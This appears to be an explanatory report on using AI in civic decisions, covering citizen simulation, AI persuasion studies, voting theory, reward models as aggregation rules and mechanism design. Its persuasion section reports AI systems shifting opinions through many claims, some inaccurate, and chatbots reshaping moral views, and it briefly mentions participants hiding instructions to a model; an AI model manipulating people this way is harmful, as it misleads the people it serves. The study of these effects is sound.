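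People in interviews typically describe themselves as they see themselves, but they may act differently. The participants also played five games for real money, including a prisoner's dilemma, and their interviews did not help to predict what they did. The transcripts would also be hard to use in practice because they total nearly 7 million words. A council would need a second program to summarize them, and that program could leave out what the interviewer had drawn out.

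### Augmented democracy

No council can interview everyone about every decision. In 2018 the researcher César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which software agents learn people's preferences and extend them to questions those people have never considered. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested the idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from a set of 67 in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro.

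The researchers fitted language models to these choices as follows:

1. They split the participants at random into two halves.
2. For each choice in the training half, they wrote a short text that described the person (age, sex, education, place and political leaning), named the two proposals and gave the one chosen. They added a copy with the proposals in reverse order, because language models can favour whichever comes first.
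3. They adjusted about 12% of each model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it reproduced the choices.
4. They gave the model descriptions of people from the other half, with the pairs those people had seen, and had it predict each choice.

The best of six models predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly, and the next three about 70%. Guessing would get 50%. The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always pick Lula's proposals and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports that the models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For instance, when people on the left chose a proposal from Lula's programme, every model was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule. The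 rule can't predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, but the models predicted 65% to 77% of these correctly.

Such a model still falls short of an agent fitted to an individual user. It had no data on the choices of the people it was predicting, so it would make identical predictions for two neighbours with the same age, sex, education and politics. The bundle rule is also a weak baseline, since it doesn't account for some proposals being popular with nearly everyone.

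The results for the whole group are more useful to a council. The researchers gave each proposal a win rate, the share of its pairings that it won, and tested how well a small sample could reproduce the win rates among all 267 people. A random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation. Adding a model's predictions for further people raised this to roughly 75%. When the sample included a quarter of the participants, the gain shrank to between 7 and 10 percentage points. The model therefore helps most when very few people have been asked, though it still estimates the opinions of the 267 volunteers rather than those of Brazilians in general.

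### Simulating individual people

To simulate a citizen, a language model needs only a description of a person and a question, and it answers within seconds. Park and colleagues collected their interviews to find out how much better the model does with a detailed description. In their first version, from 2024, the simulated people matched participants' answers on the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Later work often repeats this figure, including *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study in which simulated adults judge Canada's national AI strategy.

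The 85% is a ratio, and it looks less impressive compared with the results of simpler methods. Park and colleagues have since revised the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column below shows each accuracy divided by the 79.5% that participants reached themselves.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted | Relative to participants |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
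| Demographic description | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predictions based on someone's age, sex, race and party were hardly more accurate than predicting the most common answer for everyone. The interview did improve predictions, but a conventional statistical program trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 72.6% accuracy without a language model.

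Other tests have been less favourable. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) simulated real people from their answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and the simulations, measuring 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms. The simulations' accuracy, measured by how close their answers were to the people's on each scale, was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations given only demographics and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between a person's answers and the simulation's averaged 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers estimated that a sample of about ten real people would have predicted the average human answer as accurately as the simulations did.

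Park and colleagues' questions were easier in one respect, because their interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. The later study's questions were less closely related to the information the simulations had been given. A vote on a new local project is probably more like the later study, because few people will have said anything about the project before. Newer models may also account for part of the gap.

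Chen and colleagues ran a broader test, in which four models used only demographic descriptions to predict Americans' attitudes and the values of people in 63 countries. No model beat the best simple baseline at predicting individuals. On the international questions, all four were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline.

Predictions about whole groups are more accurate. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a specially trained system put about 4.5% of answers in the wrong category, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics. The questions were new to the system, but they came from survey series it had seen in training. A gain this small would rarely change a decision, and training the system still required surveys of real people.

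### Flattened groups and close votes

Simulated citizens from the same social group tend to resemble each other too much. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities and traced the problem to training. Models learn to produce the most likely text, so they favour a group's most typical answer and leave out less common ones. Much of the text that mentions a group is also written by outsiders, so a model's answers can reflect how outsiders see the group. For example, when asked how a person with impaired vision views immigration, one model began by saying that it could not visually observe the border.

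If each group becomes uniform, differences between groups look larger than they are. Chen and colleagues found that political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, and up to about 67% among simulated Americans. This can reverse a vote. Suppose the town votes on whether shops may open on Sundays, and a model gives every resident the majority view of their group:

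| Group | Residents | Actually in favour | Simulated as in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 22 | 40 |
| B | 35 | 14 | 0 |
| C | 25 | 13 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 49 | 65 |

The proposal narrowly fails among the residents but passes easily in the simulation, even though the model correctly predicts the majority view in all three groups.

More capable models don't seem to fix this. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the largest models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) attributes this to the later stages of training, which narrow the range of a model's answers. Describing people in more detail does help. In Park and colleagues' study, the spread of simulated answers was 70% of the human spread when the model was given demographics alone, and 87% when it was given interviews and survey answers.

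Ordinary errors also matter when a vote is close. The best models in Brazil and in Park's study were wrong about a quarter of the time. If 52 of the town's 100 residents support a proposal, a model with that error rate will on average count 39 of them as supporters, along with 12 of the 48 opponents. That makes 51, so the lead falls from 4 votes to 2. In general, an error rate of e multiplies the lead by 1 − 2e. The count will also typically differ from 51 by about 4 votes, so the model would name the wrong winner about 36% of the time and predict a tie another 9%.

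In a city of a million, random errors of this kind would nearly cancel out, but errors that favour one side would not. Suppose only 48% support the proposal, and the model gets 20% of supporters and 30% of opponents wrong. It will then report 0.8 × 48 + 0.3 × 52 = 54% in favour, however many people it simulates. Such lopsided errors are plausible, since all six models in the Brazilian study predicted liberals better than conservatives and graduates better than other people. A simulated vote is therefore least reliable when the real one is close. The losers also might not accept a result for which nobody had voted.

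### When the questioner changes the answer

A conversation about what people want can also change what they want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) measured how far AI systems can shift opinions when told to. Its four experiments covered 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

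| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement over control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers picked at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points on the scale. After practising against the AI, the debaters reached 9.7 points, still 4.1 behind it. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a one-pound bonus to charity. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

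This is awkward for a council that wants informed preferences, because the AI seems to have persuaded people by giving them information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when slowed down. Across persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at telling true claims from false ones. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied. So someone can leave such a conversation wrongly believing they are well informed.

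When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A preference that a council records at the end of a conversation may therefore have mostly faded by the time anything gets built. But these systems were told to persuade, and an interviewer told to listen would presumably have a smaller effect.

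An AI can also influence opinions on policy without discussing policy. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that reasons from moral rules and another that looks for the best overall consequences, as utilitarians do. In the first of two experiments, 124 people each discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots. In ten dilemmas, harming someone brings the better overall result, and in the other ten it doesn't. A person who rejects a share i of the harms that bring the better result and a share c of those that don't gets a utilitarian score of U = c − i and a rule-based score of D = i / (1 − U). For example, someone who rejects five of the ten harms that bring the better result and nine of the ten that don't scores 0.4 for U and 0.83 for D.

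People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on D than those who had talked to the utilitarian one. The utilitarian chatbot's group scored 0.98 higher on U. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. Psychologists usually consider differences above 0.8 large, though the sample was small.

The second experiment added a control group with no chatbot and asked its 274 American participants about 11 new policies, including compulsory vaccination and limits on gun ownership. The rule-based chatbot raised D by 0.77 standard deviations over the control group, and participants with higher D were less willing to vote for each policy. The utilitarian chatbot raised U by 0.67, but had no significant effect on policy views through either score. The policy estimates cover only influence through the moral scores. They may not equal the rule-based chatbot's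 total effect on votes, because it also lowered U. The direction still matters for a council, because a chatbot that makes people warier of new policies in general would favour the fallback, whichever project they were discussing.

A council can test whether its interviewer influences the views it collects. It could record residents' views before the interview and then assign them at random to two versions of the interviewer, one briefed by supporters of a project and one by its opponents. If the two groups give different answers afterwards, the interview is creating some of the preferences it is supposed to measure. Asking both groups again a few months later would show how much of the difference had lasted.

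## Combining conflicting preferences into one choice

Suppose the council's surveys have worked and it knows how every resident ranks the projects. Group A's order is X, Y, Z, group B's is Y, Z, X, and group C's is Z, X, Y. The council now needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one choice or ranking. For two options, majority vote is hard to beat. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that no other rule treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. With three projects, the council can put each pair to a vote:

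| Vote | Result |
|---|---|
| X against Y | X wins 65 to 35 (A and C against B) |
| Y against Z | Y wins 75 to 25 (A and B against C) |
| Z against X | Z wins 60 to 40 (B and C against A) |

Whichever project the council picks, a majority would prefer another one. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each resident's ranking is transitive. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785.

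Committees often vote on two options at a time and drop the loser. If the town starts with X against Y, X beats Y and then loses to Z. If it starts with Y against Z, X wins in the end, and if it starts with Z against X, Y does. The project left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who sets the order of votes can choose the outcome without voting.

### The Borda count and the power to write the ballot

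The Borda count avoids this by counting all the rankings at once, so the order of votes doesn't matter. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Y wins with 40 × 1 + 35 × 2 = 110 points, ahead of X with 105 and Z with 85. However, adding or removing an option can change the winner.

| Options on the ballot | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
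| X, Y and Z | 105 | 110 | 85 | Y |
| X and Y | 65 | 35 | – | X |
| X and Z | 40 | – | 60 | Z |
| X, a slightly worse copy of X, Y and Z | 205 | 145 | 145 | X |

Removing Z, which came last, changes the winner from Y to X. Adding a fourth project that does the same as X but costs a little more, so that everyone ranks it just below X, also changes the winner to X. X gets an extra point from all 100 residents, while Y gets one only from the 35 in group B.

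Agenda power is control over which options people vote on and in what order. An AI system that drafts proposals, merges similar ones or cuts a long list down to a ballot has this power even if it has no vote. It can also decide the outcome by accident, for example by failing to notice that two suggestions describe the same project, as in the last row of the table. A council can limit the danger by publishing the full list with a reason for each removal. If residents have ranked the removed options too, a program can recount the votes for every plausible shortlist and report which shortlists change the winner.

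### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that these are not just defects of two particular rules. He considered every rule that takes people's rankings and returns a ranking for the whole group, which may contain ties but no cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four conditions for such a rule:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any coherent rankings people might have, including the town's.
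- Weak Pareto: if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks X against Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y.

Arrow's theorem states that with at least three options and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority vote fails because it produces a cycle in the town instead of a ranking. The Borda count fails independence. If group C moved X above Z but kept X and Y in the same order, X would rise to 130 points and overtake Y, which would stay at 110.

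The town's cycle shows why the conditions conflict. Any ranking of the three projects must go against at least one of the three majorities. Suppose the ranking places X at least as high as Z, even though 60 residents prefer Z to X. By independence, the rule that produced it must do the same whenever group A prefers X to Z and everyone else prefers Z to X, whatever anyone thinks of Y.

Now suppose group A ranks the options X, Z, Y and everyone else puts Z first. All residents prefer Z to Y, so the combined ranking puts Z above Y. Since it also puts X at least level with Z, it must put X above Y. Groups B and C could have ranked X and Y either way. By independence, the combined ranking therefore puts X above Y whenever group A does, even if every other resident disagrees.

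Similar steps extend this power to every pair of options. We can then split group A in two and build another cycle, with everyone else as the third group. This shows that one of the halves must already have the same power. Repeating the split eventually leaves one resident, who is a dictator. Going against either of the other two majorities would have led to a dictator in group B or C instead. Geanakoplos (2005) gives a shorter proof in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* by looking for a voter who can move an option from the bottom of the group ranking to the top by changing their own vote.

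### Ways around the theorem

Arrow's rules use only rankings. If the council has the full table of points and accepts that a point is worth the same to everyone, it can add up the points and choose X. The comparison between X and Y then depends only on the points for those two options, so adding points satisfies a version of independence suited to points. But this method requires comparing one person's welfare with another's, and it gives residents a reason to exaggerate.

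Giving everyone the same range from 0 to 1 brings back the problem with irrelevant options, even though it seems to avoid the comparison. With all three projects on the list, Z beats Y by 46.9 to 39. If the council drops X, the ranges change and Y beats Z by 75 to 25.

Another solution is to restrict the rankings the rule has to handle. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no cycles if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. Suppose the town votes on its road budget, and 40 residents want 2 million, 35 want 5 million and 25 want 9 million. If their preferences are single-peaked, 5 million beats 2 million by 60 to 40 and 9 million by 75 to 25.

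The three projects don't fit on such a line because the project in the middle couldn't be anyone's last choice, but group A ranks Z last, group B ranks X last and group C ranks Y last. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, recommends checking this for Condorcet's original example as an exercise. Preferences on many budget questions are roughly single-peaked, but preferences about both the size of a budget and how to spend it may not be, and a council can't make them so.

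A lottery avoids naming one winner in advance. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on combining human judgements of AI, describes the maximal lottery, which chooses each option with a probability that depends on the sizes of the majorities. In the town, it gives X a 50% chance, Y 20% and Z 30%. When residents compare a project drawn from this lottery with any fixed project, on average as many prefer the drawn project as the fixed one. If one option beats every other by majority, the lottery always chooses it.

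Each member of group B gains 1.1 points on average from this lottery, so before the draw everyone can expect to do better than under the fallback. But there is an even chance that the draw selects X and each member of group B loses 2 points. A council may find it hard to defend that result to people who would have gained from either of the other projects.

The remaining possibility is to give up one of the conditions openly. Someone who uses the Borda count gives up independence, so they have to watch who chooses the options on the ballot. The council could also stop requiring a ranking and announce that X, Y and Z are tied. This reports the cycle accurately, but it leaves the choice to whoever breaks the tie.

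### What better AI can change

A more powerful AI system cannot get around Arrow's theorem, because the obstacle is not a lack of computing power. With three voters and three options, there are only 216 combinations of rankings without ties, and an aggregation rule is a table that assigns a group ranking to each. No way of filling in the table meets all four conditions. A language model that turns 100 rankings into a fair-sounding group ranking is also using an aggregation rule, so the theorem applies to it too. In *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (2026), Nipkow translated two of Geanakoplos's proofs into a form that a computer can check line by line.

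AI can help by collecting more than rankings. If a council asks each person to compare only two options and the result is 50 to 50, it can't tell whether people are indifferent or deeply divided. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population, if those preferences have a fairly simple structure. The time people take to answer can also show how strongly they feel. An AI interviewer could easily ask for a second comparison and record response times.

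AI can also help by finding new options. Suppose the town builds X and each member of group A pays the equivalent of 8 points into a fund, which gives 8 points to each member of B and 1.6 to each member of C. The gains for members of A, B and C are then 4, 6 and 4.6. This plan beats X by 60 to 40, Z unanimously, and Y by 65 to 0 with group B indifferent, so the town has a majority winner. But groups A and C could then propose different payments that make the gains 6, 3 and 5.6, and pass them by 65 to 35. When money can move freely between groups, a new majority can always form to replace the current plan, so the town has to end the process at some point.

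### Generative social choice

Language models can write new options in bulk. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses this ability to turn people's free-text opinions on an issue into a short list of statements, with a guarantee that the list represents the whole population proportionally. The system sends a language model two kinds of query. In one, the model predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement. In the other, it writes a statement for a group, aiming to maximize the lowest rating among the r members who like the statement most.

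For 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people, and the process is as follows:

1. The model writes the statement whose 20th-highest rating among all 100 people is as high as possible.
2. The model predicts everyone's rating of it. The 20 people with the highest ratings now have their statement, and the process sets them aside.
3. It repeats both steps with the remaining 80 people, then with 60, 40 and 20.

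If the model performs both tasks perfectly, the result has a property called balanced justified representation, which means that no group of 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while each rating the statement they were given below that level. This holds for every statement that anyone could write.

To prove this, suppose such a neglected group existed, and consider the first member the process set aside. The whole group was still present when that happened, so the model could have written the group's preferred statement, which at least 20 people would have rated at or above the required level. The statement it wrote must have had a 20th-highest rating at least as high. So this member must have rated that statement at or above the required level, which contradicts the assumption that the group was neglected.

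The model cannot read everyone's opinions at once in a large population. Fish and colleagues prove that in the case above, no process can guarantee the property if the model writes for at most 16 people at a time. The proof relies on unusual cases in which every small group has a favourite statement that nobody else likes. If opinions have more structure than that, a random sample is enough, and its size doesn't have to grow with the population.

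Real language models make mistakes, so the researchers tested both tasks using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It was off by an average of 0.93 levels in 500 predictions on a seven-level scale. It was poor at finding groups of people who might agree, so they used a conventional clustering program for that.

They then tried the whole process on abortion policy in August 2024. They collected opinions from 100 US residents, generated five statements and asked 100 other residents to rate them. Three of the statements favoured legal abortion, one opposed it, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of hardship. The researchers matched 20 raters to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a level below "well".

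That is a good result, but a much simpler method came close. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the opinions and asked for five statements in a single request, 78 raters were in the top two levels and three were below "well". The clearest advantage of the full process was that it neglected fewer people. The largest group whose members all preferred one of the other list's statements, in the sense used by the guarantee, had five people under the full process and nine under the simple one. Neither group was close to the 20 people needed to break the guarantee, though the test covered only the ten statements that people had rated.

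A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), extends the guarantee to a model that makes errors. It also limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements, so that a common opinion can take up more of the text. If each predicted rating is off by at most one level, and the written statements get at least 80% of the support of the best possible ones, a weaker guarantee holds. Any neglected group must either be smaller than 25 people in 100, instead of 20, or include someone who rates her own statement no more than two levels below the required level.

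Boehmer and colleagues tested their system on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 participants in an online discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The system had the highest average score on all four datasets. In Bowling Green, it scored 3.54 out of 6, compared with 3.06 when GPT-4o wrote the whole text at once. But GPT-4o also gave the scores, acting as the participants, and no participant saw the results. On the reviews of an obesity drug, a version with no access to the reviews scored 3.15, against 3.39 for the full system. Much of the system's apparent responsiveness to participants could therefore come from the model's general knowledge of what people tend to say.

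These systems represent disagreement but do not resolve it, so a legislature that receives five statements on abortion still has to write one law. Fish and colleagues also want people to vote on participants' own statements alongside the generated ones, and to reject the generated list if it neglects a large group. This check would protect against a biased model and against participants who hide instructions to the model in their answers.

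### The voting rule inside a language model

Any council that asks a chatbot for advice is already using an aggregation rule, because developers train language models on the judgements of many people who disagree. Typically, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y) and predicts that a rater will prefer y to z with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))). This score is the reward in the final stage of training.

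When raters want different things, the fitted scores determine whose preferences prevail, rather than just averaging out occasional mistakes as they would if all raters wanted the same thing. Halpern and colleagues show how this happens in the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer. The best fit makes each answer's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. Answers that win more often therefore get higher scores, which gives the same ranking as the Borda count. If the town's residents compared X, Y and Z as answers, X would win 52.5% of its comparisons, Y 55% and Z 42.5%, so training would favour Y.

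Like the Borda count, this training favours answers that most raters find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. In both methods, adding copies of an answer can also change the scores even if no rater has changed her mind, and a language model tends to produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, though somebody then has to decide what counts as close.

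Real training differs from the ideal case. Some developers first reduce the raters' choices on each pair to a majority verdict, so the scores follow the number of pairs an answer wins. This is the Copeland rule, and it would leave the town's three projects tied. A reward model also can't set each score separately, because the same internal numbers produce all of them, so it can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. The standard voting rules avoid this failure.

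A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains the model towards the maximal lottery without using scores. When raters reliably pick the answer they prefer, standard training can lose at least about twice as much welfare as Nash learning in the worst case. Nash learning still uses only pairwise choices, so it has no direct information about how much is at stake for each person.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) had already argued that developers should choose these rules deliberately. Bachmann and colleagues make a similar point about earlier stages of development, such as combining different people's labels for the same piece of training data. The raters are also strangers to the town, so a chatbot may recommend Y because the raters liked compromises.

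### Choosing among more options than anyone can list

An AI system that manages something over time, such as a city's food inspections, needs a plan that covers every situation that might arise. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) studies how to choose such a plan when people disagree about what matters. In its test case, a system monitors five warehouses, each in one of three conditions, and can inspect at most one at a time. There are 243 possible situations with six possible actions in each, which makes 6²⁴³ possible plans. That number has 190 digits, so nobody could rank all the plans.

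The researchers solve this geometrically, describing a plan by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. This makes each plan a point in a many-dimensional, flat-sided shape. A person's ranking of a plan is then the share of the shape's volume that she likes less. If she prefers a plan to 80% of the volume, her score for it is 0.8, whatever scale her own numbers are on. Adding up these shares gives a Borda count for plans, and maximising the lowest share protects whoever likes the plan least.

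The plan at the centre of the shape always gives every person a share of at least 1/e, or about 37%, no matter how many people there are or how much they disagree. No higher share can be guaranteed in general, although one may be possible in a particular case.

Arrow's theorem holds regardless of computing power, but computing power does matter for finding the plan that is the top choice of the most people. No known efficient method even comes close in all cases, though standard optimisation software handled examples of the size tested. In simulations with ten people who cared about different warehouses, maximising the lowest share gave the most equal results, with a Gini index of 0.06, where 0 means perfect equality. The Borda count scored 0.10, while adding up everyone's rewards scored 0.20 and nearly ignored one person.

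This comparison put the sum at a disadvantage because the researchers gave each person's losses a random scale and then measured equality after removing the scales. Removing them, like using the range from 0 to 1, ignores how much each person has at stake. Volume is also a questionable way to count options, since most of it may consist of plans that no one would consider, and beating 37% of those means little. Adding a pointless action would change the shape and could change the winner, just as the copy of X did.

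### Deciding what is acceptable

Sometimes a group only needs to decide which options are acceptable, not pick a single winner. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) call this collective consent in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* and apply it to questions such as which answers an AI system may give or which medical treatments doctors may use. Each person ranks the options and marks the ones they approve of. The group can then accept any number of options, including none.

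They consider three reasons to refuse an option: too few people approve of it, it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority, or another option is clearly better. Suppose the town's residents approve of every project they gain from. Then 65 residents approve of X, so it would pass a 50% threshold but not a 90% one. Everyone approves of Y and Z, which by itself is a reason to refuse X under the third principle.

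To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt the economist Hervé Moulin's idea that a group with a given share of the votes can veto the same share of the options. A group with a share s of the voters can block an option if none of its members approves of it and they all prefer more than a fraction 1 − s of the options to it. Group B has 35% of the votes, so it must prefer more than 65% of the projects to X. It prefers two out of three, or 66.7%, so it can block X. If it had 33 members instead of 35, it could not block X, because it would have to prefer more than 67% of the projects.

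The slightly worse copy of X is a problem for this rule too. With four projects on the list, group B prefers only two of them, or 50%, to X, so it can block the copy but not X. Under this rule alone, someone who wants X could get it past the minority by also proposing a worse version. The third principle would still exclude X, as long as Y or Z remained on the list.

Dong and colleagues recommend combining a check for clearly better options with a version in which a minority's power to block an option also depends on how many people approve of it. In tests on five datasets from elections, ethical judgements of AI and moral dilemmas, rules that could break one of the three principles in theory also broke it in practice. All of these rules leave both Y and Z acceptable, so the council would still need another procedure to choose between them.

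## Getting honest answers from people with something to gain

The aggregation rules so far assume that residents report truthfully. But residents who know the rule can often get a better result by reporting something false.

Under the Borda count, Y beats X by 110 points to 105. Group C likes Y least, so its members could rank X first, Z second and Y last, although they prefer Z to X. X would then get 130 points, Y would still get 110 and Z would fall to 60. X is worth 3 points to each member of C, while Y is worth only 1. Six of the 25 members would be enough to change the result, because each adds one point to X's total. Group B can't counter this, since it already gives Y as many points as it can and X none.

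Adding up reported gains is even easier to manipulate. With honest reports, X wins by 485 to 355. If each member of group B claims to lose 6 points from X instead of 2, X falls to 345 and Y wins with 355, so B's members gain 6 points each instead of losing 2. Group A's members can respond by claiming to gain 13 points each from X instead of 12, which puts X back ahead with 385. Either group can exaggerate further, and soon the totals only show which group exaggerates most.

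Halpern and colleagues showed that reward training resembles the Borda count, so a group of raters could promote a chatbot's answer the way group C promotes X.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that hardly any voting rule is. The theorem, which Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, take as their starting point, covers every rule that meets these conditions:

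- It names a single winner and leaves nothing to chance.
- There are at least three options, and each of them wins for some set of ballots.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- No voter is a dictator, whose favourite wins whatever the others want.

For every such rule, there is at least one set of rankings at which some voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting. The theorem doesn't imply that this happens in every election. Switching to instant-runoff voting, another familiar rule, wouldn't help the town. It eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots on to their next choice. Z goes out first, its 25 votes pass to X, and X beats Y by 65 to 35. If six members of group B put Z first, Y goes out instead and Z beats X by 60 to 40, a result group B prefers.

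Relaxing a condition can remove the incentive to lie. With only two options, majority vote is strategy-proof. Drawing one resident's ballot at random and following it is also strategy-proof, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome. But this method gives X a 40% chance however much group B dislikes it.

Restricting the possible preferences also works. In the earlier vote on the road budget, preferences were single-peaked. If the council adopts the median request, 5 million, the 25 residents who want 9 million can't raise it by asking for 20 million, because the median depends on how many requests are above it, not on how large they are. If the council used the average instead, the same exaggeration would raise the budget from 4.8 million to 7.55 million. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the median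 is both strategy-proof and optimal in a similar problem, choosing where to put a shared facility.

### Charging people for their effect on others

For choices like X, Y and Z, economists have another tool, which is money. A mechanism is a set of rules saying what people report or do and what outcome and payments follow. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the best-known honest one between 1961 and 1973. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, charges each participant for the loss that its report causes the others. The town can use it by treating each group as one agent that reports its total gains:

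| Group | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 120 | 80 |
| B | −70 | 210 | 105 |
| C | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 485 | 355 | 285 |

1. Each group reports its row of the table.
2. The council chooses the project with the largest total, which is X.
3. For each group in turn, the council leaves out that group's row and finds the project that would then have won. Without A, this is Y, which gives B and C 235 points.
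4. Each group pays the difference between what the others would have gained without it and what they gain now. B and C gain only 5 points from X, so A pays 235 − 5 = 230. X would still win without B or without C, so those groups pay nothing.

A group's result is its own gain from the chosen project, plus the others' reported gains from that project, minus what the others would have gained without the group. The group can't influence the last amount, so it wants the project with the largest sum of the first two. The council chooses that project if the group reports honestly, so honesty is optimal.

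Group B's earlier lie now backfires. If its members claim to lose 6 points each from X, Y still wins. But without B, A and C would have gained 555 points from X. They gain only 145 from Y, so B has to pay the difference of 410. B gains 210 from Y, so it loses 200 points overall, compared with 70 if it had been honest.

B does best by answering honestly but still loses those 70 points. Group A pays 230 points, more than three times B's loss, and none of it goes to B.

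### Why the council cannot hand the money back

The council could share A's payment equally among the 100 residents. Each would get 2.3 points, so each member of group B would gain 0.3 instead of losing 2, and everybody would be better off than under the fallback. But A's payment depends on what B reports. If B's members claim to lose 5 points each, X still wins by 380 to 355, but A has to pay 335 and each resident's share rises to 3.35, so B's members gain about a point each by lying.

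A refund preserves honesty only if it doesn't depend on the recipient's own report. The council could give B a third of what the mechanism would collect if B didn't exist. Without B, A would pay only 25 points, for depriving C of Z, so B would get about 8 points towards its loss of 70.

Most of the money therefore has to leave the town, perhaps as a gift to another town. After paying 230 points, the residents have 255 between them, fewer than the 355 they would have had from Y with no payments. In the 1970s Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that no strategy-proof mechanism can always choose the option with the largest total and also leave no surplus or deficit. Outside this example, VCG also favours people who can pay more, as the compensation test does.

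### Voluntary deals between people with secrets

The council could settle for a weaker kind of honesty, in which telling the truth is best on average as long as the others do too. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that even this is too much to ask of many voluntary deals. Their theorem concerns one seller and one buyer. Each knows what the item is worth to them but has only a range of possible values for the other, and the two ranges overlap, so neither can be sure that a sale is worthwhile. The two values are statistically independent. Under these conditions, no mechanism can do all of the following:

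- complete every sale in which the buyer values the item more than the seller does;
- leave both sides, given what each knows, at least as well off on average as if they had walked away;
- pay for itself, without money from outside.

Suppose the town wants to buy a field. The lowest price the owner would accept and the highest the town would pay are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100,000 dollars. The owner has a reason to overstate her figure and the town to understate its own, so some sales that would benefit both fall through. The best possible mechanism completes the sale only if the town's figure is at least 25,000 dollars above the owner's, and it achieves 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains from trade. An outside funder could make the remaining beneficial sales possible, but the subsidy would average about 16,700 dollars, as much as all the gains from trade.

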